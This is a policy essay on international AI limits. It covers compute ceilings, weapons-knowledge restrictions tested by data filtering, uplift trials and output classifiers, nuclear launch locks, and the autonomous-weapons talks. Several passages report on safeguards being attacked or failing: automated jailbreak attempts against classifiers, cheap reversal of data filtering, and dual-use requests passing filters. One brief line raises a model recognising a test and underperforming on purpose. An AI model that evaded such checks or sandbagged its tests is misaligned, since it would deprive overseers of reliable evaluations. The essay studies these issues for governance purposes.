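Pretraining also accounts for a shrinking share of AI progress. Developers then train models further by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training program strengthens whatever led to success. Finished models also use compute when they answer, and many now work through long chains of reasoning first. Mowshowitz concludes from OpenAI's record that pretraining changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all the progress came from later training and from reasoning. Epoch AI, a research group, likewise found that an acceleration in capabilities coincided with heavier reinforcement learning and more compute used to answer.

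*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that among models with downloadable weights, those with the same pretraining loss still improved at 52 percent of the pace of the best models, with a range of 35 to 75 percent. By that estimate, a limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress, and it might slow it less because developers would put more effort into whatever the limit didn't cover.

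A limit on operations can include reinforcement learning, as the draft treaty's definition of training does. But the treaty's limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training still allows a lot of it. The example model needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations to write a token and about 6 × 10¹¹ to learn from it, so it could make about 12 million attempts of 10,000 tokens each before reaching the limit. Nobody has shown that this is too little to produce a dangerous new ability, particularly in a model that is already strong.

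A ceiling on training does not restrict the compute used to run a model. An answer with 100,000 tokens of reasoning takes the example model about 2 × 10¹⁶ operations, which 16 H100s at top speed can do in little more than a second. An operator could let the model reason a hundred times longer, or run a thousand copies, without changing its training total. Scholefield and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether thresholds should count this compute. Counting it would mean monitoring everything users do with a model, which governments and companies would resist much more strongly than a check on training.

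Scher and colleagues concede that once someone has trained a model that is dangerous to use, a treaty must control use as well as training. They therefore wanted governments to act before that happened, and thought their plan was sufficient for the AI of 2025. Developers have since trained much stronger models, and a treaty with the same compute limits would allow those models to keep running.

### When to raise the ceiling

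Governments would be more willing to accept a ceiling if they knew how it might end. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) asks what should happen before the parties raise it. None of the earlier treaties in the study, which range from nuclear arms control to protection of the ozone layer, includes a test for when its purpose has been achieved. Most set a duration or describe how a dissatisfied state may leave.

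Finke grades the possible conditions on how accurately they track the danger, how easily states can verify them, how much sovereignty they preserve and whether they have precedents. A fixed time limit is easy to verify but tracks the danger poorly, since developers could use the waiting period to prepare for a burst of training. A condition based on progress in safety research tracks it more accurately but leaves more room for dispute. In one version, an expert council would list unsolved problems, and the compute limit would rise once researchers had solved them.

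Provable guarantees could be on that list. Finke, using Tegmark and Omohundro's programme as the model, suggests that the parties might raise the ceiling once developers could build AI systems that provably met safety requirements and provided a significant share of the economic benefit of unrestricted ones. Each government could check the proof for itself, but the parties would need to agree on the theorem in advance. Companies with billions at stake would then look for the easiest system to build that satisfied the theorem's wording. If the theorem covered everything people mean by safety, developers might never prove it, and the temporary ceiling would become permanent.

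Finke mentions provable guarantees only as a possibility and notes that many developers regard them as intractable. Finke recommends a five-year agreement during which a new organisation would propose the conditions, rather than any particular safety test. If the parties could not agree on the conditions within those five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, which is roughly how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far.

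At a threefold gain each year, a fixed ceiling would loosen 243-fold over the five years before the parties had to agree on any condition for raising it. Finke accepts that a compute limit slows AI development without stopping it. The parties would need to decide early whether to lower the ceiling, probably before they had agreed on when to raise it.

### Whether a ceiling favours the leader

A country that is behind can object that the leader is proposing a limit once it has what it needs. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Under the draft treaty, both countries could keep using models they had already trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, but neither could train new ones above that ceiling. China could not close the gap with a bigger model, so it would have to wait for better methods to produce an equally good one under the ceiling, and the treaty also aims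 to stop research on better methods. The better the treaty worked, the longer the American lead in existing models would last. That would make it hard to dismiss Dong's complaint that "frontier threshold" has become a term of American industrial policy.

Many Americans would make the opposite objection. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan, since the United States would give up the chance to extend it. A ceiling on each run would also reduce the value of America's larger supply of advanced chips, because the two countries would train new models under the same limit. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a seven-month lead in methods is worth less than a doubling of compute. China would gain some assurance that the United States was not about to build a far more powerful system, but American companies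 could still use their extra chips to run more copies of the models they already had.

Other countries have more reason to object. The draft would deny states outside the agreement access to AI chips, and members would have no veto unless they joined the Executive Council. The council could grow, and the coalition could offer members security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure, but France or India might reasonably see the arrangement as a permanent privilege for two powers.

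The parties could reduce the unfairness by retiring their largest existing models, as the naval powers scrapped their ships. Deleting a model is harder to verify than scrapping a ship, because no proof can show that nobody kept a copy. A more practical approach would be to leave the retired models off the list of programs that monitored data centres may run. This would not work for models whose weights are already public, and it would require both governments to give up systems that their companies, and perhaps their armed forces, use every day.

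## Limits on knowledge of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons

A limit on weapons knowledge would remove only a model's ability to help people build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, whereas a ceiling on training compute would hold back everything the model can do. Of all the proposed red lines, this one seems to require rivals to give up the least. Neither the United States nor China wants terrorists to get expert help from AI, and an epidemic that began with a laboratory accident in one country would soon reach the other. Both have joined the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons, and both have promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to help states without nuclear weapons to make them.

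The September 2025 version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework warns of the same risk, that extremists and terrorists could use AI to gain knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. A rule against AI helping with these weapons also largely avoids the disputes over speech norms.

Some experts still doubt that rivals would agree. *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Lewis, 2026) argues that arms control between the superpowers grew out of the fear they shared during the Cuban Missile Crisis, and that no such fear unites governments over AI. China seems to believe that it can manage the risks without pausing development, and in past talks on conventional arms it proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. Lewis adds that even with AI, biological weapons are unpredictable and may infect the attacker. China's view on pausing matters less here,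 because a developer can leave out weapons knowledge and continue all other development. The risk of infecting their own side also deters governments more than it deters a small group whose members expect to die.

### An American proposal to verify the biological weapons ban

At the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025, President Trump unexpectedly promised to lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The convention has no inspectors, and in 2001 the United States rejected a verification protocol that had taken years to negotiate. Trump's proposal would use AI to verify compliance with the treaty rather than limit what AI systems know, but it suggested that the United States was ready to discuss biological weapons with its rivals again.

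Russia called the proposal "brilliant" (Fluegel, 2025, *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*). In an October statement to a General Assembly committee, the United States (2025) offered a "suite" of tools instead of a single system. CBW Events, which reports on the treaty's meetings, quotes a November policy paper from China that calls for a legally binding protocol with effective verification. In the same report, CBW Events asks whether states would trust an AI verifier if nobody could see how it reached its conclusions, a problem that proof certificates are meant to avoid.

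Little followed. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* describes a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December at which Thomas DiNanno, an American under secretary of state, suggested using AI to help governments complete their treaty reports, flag worrying research and screen DNA orders. He also said that AI could "possibly support eventual verification measures" but did not explain how, and the United States submitted no working paper. In August 2026, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), American delegates questioned the words "legally-binding" in a draft on verification and tried to delete a reference to biosecurity guidelines named after the Chinese city of Tianjin. China insisted that the text at least "acknowledge" the guidelines. Delegates had provisionally agreed about 93.5 percent of the text by the end of that session, and their last five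 days of talks begin on 7 December. All three governments say they want a stronger ban but have not settled whether new rules would bind them, and an AI treaty would face the same disagreement.

### Why the forbidden knowledge is hard to define

A formal specification would need a set H of forbidden answers, so that engineers could try to prove this:

*For every prompt x, the model's answer to x is not in H.*

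If negotiators define the forbidden knowledge precisely, by writing down the facts and steps that a weapon-maker needs, the treaty becomes a weapons manual. Even a list of headings could show a reader which problems matter most. Some of this knowledge is also secret, and no nuclear power would show a rival its warhead designs to stop AI systems from describing them. Negotiators could instead forbid answers that "substantially help" to make a weapon. They could safely publish that rule, but no proof checker could apply it, because how much an answer helps depends on what the reader already knows.

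The user's purpose is just as hard to define. NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*, from an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, calls biological tools a near-ideal example of dual-use technology, because using one reveals almost nothing about the user's intent.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 handles a similar difficulty by combining two definitions. Under the first, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical weapons, and holds only types and amounts that fit that purpose. The second is a set of public lists, called schedules, of chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection. The schedules give inspectors something exact to check, while the purpose test also applies to chemicals that aren't listed.

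In 2018, for example, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok nerve agent that was not on any schedule. The attack still broke the convention, because poisoning people is not a permitted purpose. States added Novichok agents to the schedules the next year. Under the same purpose test, police may use tear gas against rioters, but armies may not use it as a method of warfare. The United States statement cites three reports in which the convention's inspectorate found riot control agents in munitions from the front lines in Ukraine.

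An AI agreement could copy this arrangement by requiring proofs for an exact list and leaving a wider ban based on purpose to ordinary diplomacy. But publishing a list of dangerous facts would reveal them, while naming a chemical does not tell anyone how to make it. The AI list would therefore have to name broad subjects or sources, which would also cover much harmless knowledge.

### Leaving the material out of training

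The list is easiest to apply to training data. Let D be a model's training data and f a filter that both sides have agreed on, which returns 1 for a forbidden document and 0 for any other:

*For every document d in D, f(d) = 0.*

Anyone with the training data D can run the filter to check that it catches nothing in D, and a zero-knowledge proof could show this without revealing the data. Together with a proof that training on D produced the model's weights, this would establish that the model was not trained on anything the filter catches. The model might still be able to work out the same knowledge from the data that remains.

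*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested the filtering of training data on language models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The strictest filter removed every document containing two or more terms from a list of biological vocabulary, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents, without noticeable harm to unrelated abilities. The filtered models did poorly on questions related to biological threats, and resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of relevant text. That was more than ten times what models with safeguards added after training could withstand. But the filtered models could still use such material when someone included it in a prompt.

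For the last stage of training, O'Brien and colleagues also tested a filter in which a small neural network reviewed the suspicious documents and returned many harmless ones to the training data. The simpler filter, which only matches words, would suit a treaty better because word matching is simple to prove. The network used 0.83 percent as many operations as the training. If a zero-knowledge proof takes a thousand times as much computation as the work it covers, proving the network's review alone would take about eight times as much computation as the training.

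Filtering training data seems to become more effective as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and word fragments instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the compute. When they removed whole documents, the filtered model matched an unfiltered one trained with about a 30th of the compute. Weapons knowledge may be harder to filter out than medical knowledge, since filtering seems to work better on broad fields than on narrow behaviours (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

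*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to providing a treaty schedule. It defines six lists of proteins to leave out of the training data for models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. The broadest list covers all viral proteins and their close relatives, and each list after it is a subset of the one before, down to influenza A alone. Biologists can publish and check such lists without explaining how to make anything. With all viral proteins left out, enlarging the model from 8 million to 3 billion parameters brought only 36 percent of the usual improvement in predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but 99 percent for other proteins. Much of the loss was in one family, the retroviruses, so a developer could comply with the list and still have a model that was almost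 as good as before on some other viruses.

### Measuring how much a model helps

A rule could instead limit uplift, which is how much a model improves people's chances of completing a dangerous task. Researchers measure it by giving the same harmless but related tasks to two groups, only one of which may use AI:

*U = success rate with AI ÷ success rate with the internet alone*

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for such studies and for thresholds for unacceptable risk. Suppose two states agree that U must not exceed 2.

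*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial of this kind up to that time. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks modelled on the production of a virus. One group had leading AI models with the safety classifiers switched off, and the other had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet-only group, but the AI group got further in most of the individual steps. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks put U at about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

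On computer-based tasks, AI helped much more. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it (range 2.63 to 6.87). On three of four tests, novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet. The AI models often did better alone than novices did with AI help, so more skilful users might have gained more.

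Models of the same generation would therefore probably meet the limit of 2 in the laboratory test and clearly exceed it in the computer-based test. A state that wanted a lenient treaty would argue for the laboratory test, which is closer to real weapons work but much slower. If 6.6 percent of people succeed without AI, researchers need about 320 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling, four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Developers would release new models before such a trial ended. Both studies used models from 2025, and neither measured how much AI helps a trained biologist. Lewis reports that in August 2026 American researchers used AI to design new viruses that infect only bacteria.

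Engineers could prove the narrower claim that a particular model scored below a certain limit on a fixed set of questions. But the score can be misleading. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent on a widely used test of biological threat knowledge, where random guessing among the four options would score 25 percent. A limit just above 25 percent would therefore fail some models that lack the knowledge, and raising it above 46 percent to avoid this would pass some that have it.

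### Filtering the answers

A developer that keeps its model on its own computers can check every answer before sending it. Let C(y) be the danger score that a classifier, usually another neural network, gives to an answer y, and let τ be the score at which it blocks the answer. Engineers could prove that the software between the model and its users obeys this rule:

*It sends y only if C(y) < τ.*

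Like the theorem about the launcher, this holds for every request and does not depend on how the model works. But it does not show that C recognises dangerous answers, which people can only measure by testing. In 2025 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested their classifiers with 10,000 machine-written attempts to obtain forbidden information. With the classifiers, the success rate fell from 86 to 4.4 percent, while the model refused an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary requests and needed 23.7 percent more computation. At a success rate of 4.4 percent, the chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts would be about 89 percent, so operators would also need to notice persistent users and suspend them.

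Dual-use research is harder for a classifier to judge. NTI cites a case from Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 in which Claude answered a user whose work could have contributed to a biological weapon. The classifiers did not block the exchange because the research was explicitly about attenuation, which means weakening a pathogen and is also a way to make vaccines. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards.

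Two governments would also have to agree on the classifier. Each could supply its own and require every answer to pass both, but the US government could not easily tell whether a Chinese classifier also blocked political content.

### Testing against a secret standard

Each government could keep its test secret and learn only whether the rival's model had passed. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, has already done something similar, though with a company it trusts, and rival states would lack that trust. Its experts tested Claude for nuclear risks and helped Anthropic build a classifier, which Anthropic said in 2025 was 96 percent accurate in preliminary tests.

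Arms-control researchers have studied the similar problem of confirming that a warhead due for dismantling is real without revealing its design to the inspector. In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a zero-knowledge method that compares the warhead with a reference warhead, for example one that inspectors have picked from a deployed missile. A neutron beam passes through each warhead to detectors behind it. Beforehand, the owner loads each detector with a secret number of counts, chosen so that every detector behind a genuine warhead will end at the same total.

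Suppose the target total for each detector is 5,000, and 1,800 neutrons would reach a certain detector through the reference warhead. The owner preloads that detector with a count of 3,200. If the other warhead is identical, every detector ends near 5,000, give or take about 71 through chance, and the inspector sees a blank image. A fake that let 2,100 neutrons through at that point would produce a total of 5,300.

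The owner might try to hide the fake by loading its detectors differently. But the owner must prepare both sets of detectors before the inspector decides at random which set goes behind which warhead. Half the time, the altered set would go behind the reference warhead and reveal the cheating. After ten checks, the owner would have about one chance in 1,000 of escaping detection. Researchers have since tested the idea on arrangements of metal cubes.

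An AI version would be easier in two respects. A cryptographic fingerprint can show whether the model under test is exactly the one in use. The proof would also be practical to compute, unlike a proof about a whole training run. If a model with 100 billion parameters generates 1,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each, it performs about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations. With a thousandfold overhead, the proof would take 2 × 10²⁰ operations, which 16 H100 chips at top speed could do in about three and a half hours.

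The warhead inspection method would still need large changes to work for AI. A warhead inspector has nothing to hide, but an AI test must keep both the developer's weights and the examining state's questions secret. An ordinary zero-knowledge proof would hide only the weights, because whoever computes the answers can see the questions. The parties would need either a way to compute on encrypted data, which would take far more computation, or a sealed computer that both had inspected and that reported only "pass" or "fail". They would also need a pass mark, since there is no reference model that every safe model should match. Unlike a warhead, a model might also recognise the test and answer badly on purpose.

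A state could also abuse the secrecy of its questions. It might ask about its rival's military research to find out what the model had learned, or add political questions to fail a model it disliked. The parties could limit the number of tests and require several hundred questions in each, so that one result revealed little. The examining state could publish a fingerprint of its questions beforehand to stop it from changing them later, and scientists from both sides could read a random sample.

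### Exemptions for defence laboratories

The biological weapons ban allows work with pathogens for protection. Defence laboratories would want models with weapons knowledge to help them develop vaccines, recognise an attack and trace its source. Nuclear powers would want them to help maintain their arsenals. Developers could provide such models without weakening the limits on public ones. Maiwald and colleagues describe a training method that confines sensitive knowledge to a small part of a model, which the developer can delete from the public version and keep for trusted users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users of a filtered model access to a separate database.

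The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a state to hold up to one tonne in total of the most restricted chemicals for research, medicine and protection, and requires it to declare where it makes them. An AI treaty could similarly allow unrestricted models only on listed machines in declared laboratories. But limiting quantity would achieve less with software, because one running copy could assist an entire weapons programme.

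Governments already suspect each other's laboratories. Russia wants the biological treaty's confidence-building reports to cover military laboratories overseas, and Fluegel notes that Russia has spread disinformation about American-Ukrainian laboratories for years. The United States says that some countries are pursuing biological weapons. At the August talks, delegates disagreed over whether a passage should say "peaceful uses" or "purposes not prohibited", which arguably leaves more room for military research. NTI warns that if Washington seeks superiority in AI while shutting China out, Beijing may start to suspect American intentions over biological weapons too. With an exemption, the AI treaty would do little about that suspicion, but it could still make weapons knowledge harder for terrorists to obtain, which is the danger both governments have the most reason to reduce.

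### Models that anyone can download

An output filter does not help once people can run a model without it. Leaving material out of the training data still has some effect after a developer publishes the weights, so it suits the Chinese companies that release their best models openly. But it is cheap to reverse. In the most expensive case that Maiwald and colleagues measured, restoring the lost performance of a 3-billion-parameter protein model took $47 to $79 of computing. They estimate that reversing the data filtering on O'Brien's language model would cost less than $100. If the cost rose in proportion to size, reversing it for a protein model 100 times as large would cost about $5,000 to $8,000. An attacker would also need suitable data and some skill, which may be greater obstacles than the money.

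A proof about training data would therefore cover only the model as the developer released it, not later modifications. The parties could forbid developers to publish the most capable models, but China would probably object, as it would to a ban on self-copying. Beijing could accuse Washington of proposing a limit that would restrict only its rival, as Lewis accuses China of doing.

Controls on DNA synthesis would work whichever AI model gave the advice. Companies that make DNA to order can check each order against a list of dangerous sequences, and both DiNanno and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* favour more of this screening. American, European and Chinese scientists, including Andrew Yao, one of the founders of the dialogues that produced the Beijing red lines, helped to develop a free screening service called SecureDNA. It encrypts the comparison,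 which keeps the list secret from the DNA company and the order secret from the service. Engineers could try to prove that a synthesiser never starts work without this check, and the proof would be about ordinary software. States would need other controls for chemical and nuclear weapons.

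## Human control over nuclear launch and military force

Scientists and campaigners proposed most of the red lines for AI, but the American and Chinese leaders have endorsed one. In 2024 they agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2026, according to the US Treasury secretary, they extended the idea to military force in general. Engineers could state the nuclear rule exactly and prove that a launch system obeys it. The wider rule is much harder to state exactly, because a person can approve an attack while knowing little about the target.

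### From Lima to Shenzhen

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser said that the two countries had never made this statement before. Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary made the same point, so both governments put the pledge in writing, each in its own account of the meeting.

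Neither country gave up much by making the pledge. According to The Edge Singapore, Sullivan said that neither had been about to hand its nuclear weapons over to AI, and he called human control a "straightforward proposition" and a good place to start.

Xi and Donald Trump discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). In September, a few days before they met again in Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two countries had set up a dialogue on AI. He said the United States had also proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work.

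The Washington summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). But the two governments announced a channel for AI incidents and faster work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House said the leaders had also agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November.

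Trump and Xi sounded far apart in public. On the morning of 24 September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed. Hours later, standing beside Trump at the White House, Xi spoke of ensuring that AI development is "always under human control". Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, sees a gap between Trump's public position and his administration's private diplomacy.

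At their next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said that the two leaders had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China's account again said that AI should stay "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The next day, Bessent described a much more specific agreement in a television interview. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes three versions of it:

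- Humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that super intelligence makes.
- Super intelligence "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

These are different rules. The first covers every military decision, even one to jam a single radar, while the other two cover only "major" actions and don't define how large those must be. Under the third, a general could approve an air campaign and let AI choose every target in it. Someone who only watches a screen is also arguably "involved".

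Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that the agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. Xi's phrase is compatible with all three of Bessent's versions but confirms none of them. The 2024 pledge is narrower, and there is much stronger evidence that both sides made it.

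### Locks on nuclear weapons

Engineers built a requirement for human authorisation into nuclear weapons long before modern AI. A permissive action link is a lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters the correct code. President Kennedy ordered these locks in 1962 for American weapons stationed in Europe, partly so that nobody who seized one could use it. The United States could share the basic design with the Soviet Union without revealing its codes, and it did so because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have endangered Americans too.

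Suppose a code has six digits and the lock disables the weapon after ten wrong attempts. A thief who guesses at random has ten chances in a million, or one in 100,000, of unlocking the weapon. With twelve digits, the chance falls to one in 100 billion.

A digital launch system could follow the same principle, with cryptographic signatures in place of a typed code. The specification would be:

*Launch(w, t) ⇒ there is an authorisation a such that Valid(a, w, t)*

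In words, if weapon w launches at time t, someone has issued an authorisation that is valid for that weapon at that time. To count as valid, an authorisation must:

- carry the signatures of two people on an agreed list
- name the weapon
- not have expired
- not have served for an earlier launch
- not have been cancelled.

If only one small program, the gate, can send the launch signal, engineers can prove the property by showing that every path to that signal passes all five checks, much as they would for the launcher in the ban on self-copying. The order of the steps matters here too. If the gate checked for a cancellation before waiting for the second signature, it would miss a cancellation that arrived during the wait, and the weapon would launch on a withdrawn order.

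This proof would not depend on the AI in the rest of the command system either, but its world model would have to assume that nobody can forge a signature, that people rather than software hold the keys, and that no other wiring can start a launch.

A state could satisfy the formula and still defeat its purpose. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the US Air Force had kept the launch codes of its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977 so that a code could never delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. Leaders could also sign authorisations in advance. *The Dead Hand* (2009), by David Hoffman, describes a Soviet system called Perimeter that leaders could switch on in a crisis. If it then detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leaders, officers in a bunker would receive the authority to launch. If a program replaced those officers, a signature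 from weeks earlier would still satisfy the formula.

Requiring authorisations to expire within minutes would close that gap, but a government that fears a surprise attack on its leaders might refuse, because its deterrent depends on being able to retaliate after they are dead. The formula also specifies only when a weapon must not launch, so a weapon that never worked would satisfy it. Every nuclear power wants its weapons to work when it gives the order, and a lock is one more thing that can fail. The US Navy had no such locks on its submarine missiles throughout the Cold War.

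Treaty verification would be harder still, because neither country would show the other its launch software. They could agree on a public reference design with a proof certificate, and each could build its own version. Neither could confirm that the other had installed it, but each would be safer if the other did, as with the original locks. Each could benefit without a promise in return.

The largest gap is in the advice leaders receive. If an AI system misread radar data and led a president to believe that missiles were on their way, the president's order would be valid and the theorem would still be true. The 2024 pledge covers "the decision", which may or may not include the warnings and options behind it. Britain, France and the United States had gone further in a joint paper for the 2022 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, promising human control over actions critical to informing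 such decisions as well as carrying them out. Nobody has a formal specification for human control over informing decisions, because it depends on how much people rely on a machine's output.

### The strike on the school in Minab

Reliance on machines became a public issue during the American-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system made by Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) covers the causes that US officials have given to the press: outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

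Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

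Amodei's remark describes how such systems are supposed to work and is weak evidence about what happened in Minab. The public record does not establish who approved the strike, what that person saw, whether the software suggested the school as a target, or who received the warnings.

The exact rule, that no strike may happen without a valid human authorisation, would have been easy to apply. But if an officer approved the target, the strike that killed the children met that rule. This seems more likely than not, given what officials have said about stale intelligence, but it is not certain. A gate like the one for nuclear launch would at least have left a signed record of who approved the strike and when.

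The pace of the attacks suggests that an approval might involve little scrutiny. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If ten officers shared the work around the clock, each would have had about 14 minutes per target. Planners may have approved many of the targets well before the war, which would have given them more time but made the intelligence older.

Armed forces could add further exact conditions. The gate could block any target whose latest photograph was more than 30 days old, or any target on a list of schools and hospitals. It could also make the officer wait ten minutes before signing. Engineers could prove that the gate enforces each condition, and the one on photographs addresses the kind of failure officials describe. But an analyst can mislabel a new photograph, a list can omit a school, and an officer can spend the ten minutes on something else.

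These conditions miss what campaigners call "meaningful human control", which roughly means that the person understands the attack and can actually stop it. No one has turned this into a property that a proof checker could test. Armed forces could measure part of it by mixing known false targets into an officer's queue. If a careful officer approves one false target in ten, the chance of approving three in a row is one in 1,000, so an officer who does so is probably not checking. An army could use such results internally but would not willingly show them to a rival.

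### Autonomous weapons talks in Geneva

States have argued for years over similar wording under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons with excessively cruel or indiscriminate effects. A group of government experts spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's December draft, describes such weapons as combinations of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, explains that the experts call this a characterisation because states could not agree on a definition.

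A few states, including China, Israel, Russia and the United States, insisted on keeping the word "lethal". The group's mandate already included the word, but keeping it could narrow any future rule. For example, a state might argue that a drone built to destroy radar stations is not a lethal weapon, even if people work in the stations.

The experts also debated "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Adding "context-appropriate" makes the phrase easier to accept, since each army can decide what its context requires. But the phrase cannot serve as a formal specification until someone lists the contexts and the requirements for each.

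The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch, called the result "monumental", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week. The agreed elements include a requirement of control and human judgement. But Russia told the same meeting that states should choose their own forms and methods of control, and that it saw no convincing case for new prohibitions. Türkiye put on record that this wording creates no new legal standard and does not require constant human control of a weapon, United Nations transcripts show. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought far-reaching changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

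States could agree on a phrase because each kept its own interpretation of it, as with the undefined "nuclear explosion" in the test ban treaty. They were less willing to make the phrase law. When the treaty's members met in November to decide on the next step, a clear majority initially supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed on the last night. At about two in the morning, the text on the screen was a promise to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

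States will now "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status they have not settled, and any one of them can block the result. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes the weaker outcome to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia. Max Tegmark, who co-wrote the proposal for provably safe systems, called the outcome an "empty agreement". The American position is hard to reconcile with what Bessent was saying the same week, unless the administration objects mainly to binding rules among many states, as its earlier votes suggest. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States supported a UN resolution on military AI in 2024 but later voted against a similar one, objecting to a "global governance regime" with "centralized control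 over a critical technology".

### Parallel steps or written commitments

In July 2026, before the Washington and Shenzhen meetings, Sheehan (2026) argued in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that formal agreements were likely to achieve little, and that binding, enforceable ones were probably impossible for now. Under what Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, calls "AI safety in parallel", each country would reduce risks for its own reasons, whatever the other did, and they would exchange methods for testing and safeguarding their models. Sheehan argues that if a technique made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, Americans should probably want even an adversary to adopt it.

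The nuclear locks fit this argument, as would a reference design for a launch gate, which would make unauthorised launches less likely without making anyone's missiles more accurate. Sheehan also expects regular talks to show officials whether the other side understands a risk, which is easier to judge than its intentions. Sheehan does not want China to trade safety measures for access to American chips, because a government that adopts such measures as a half-hearted concession will not carry them out properly.

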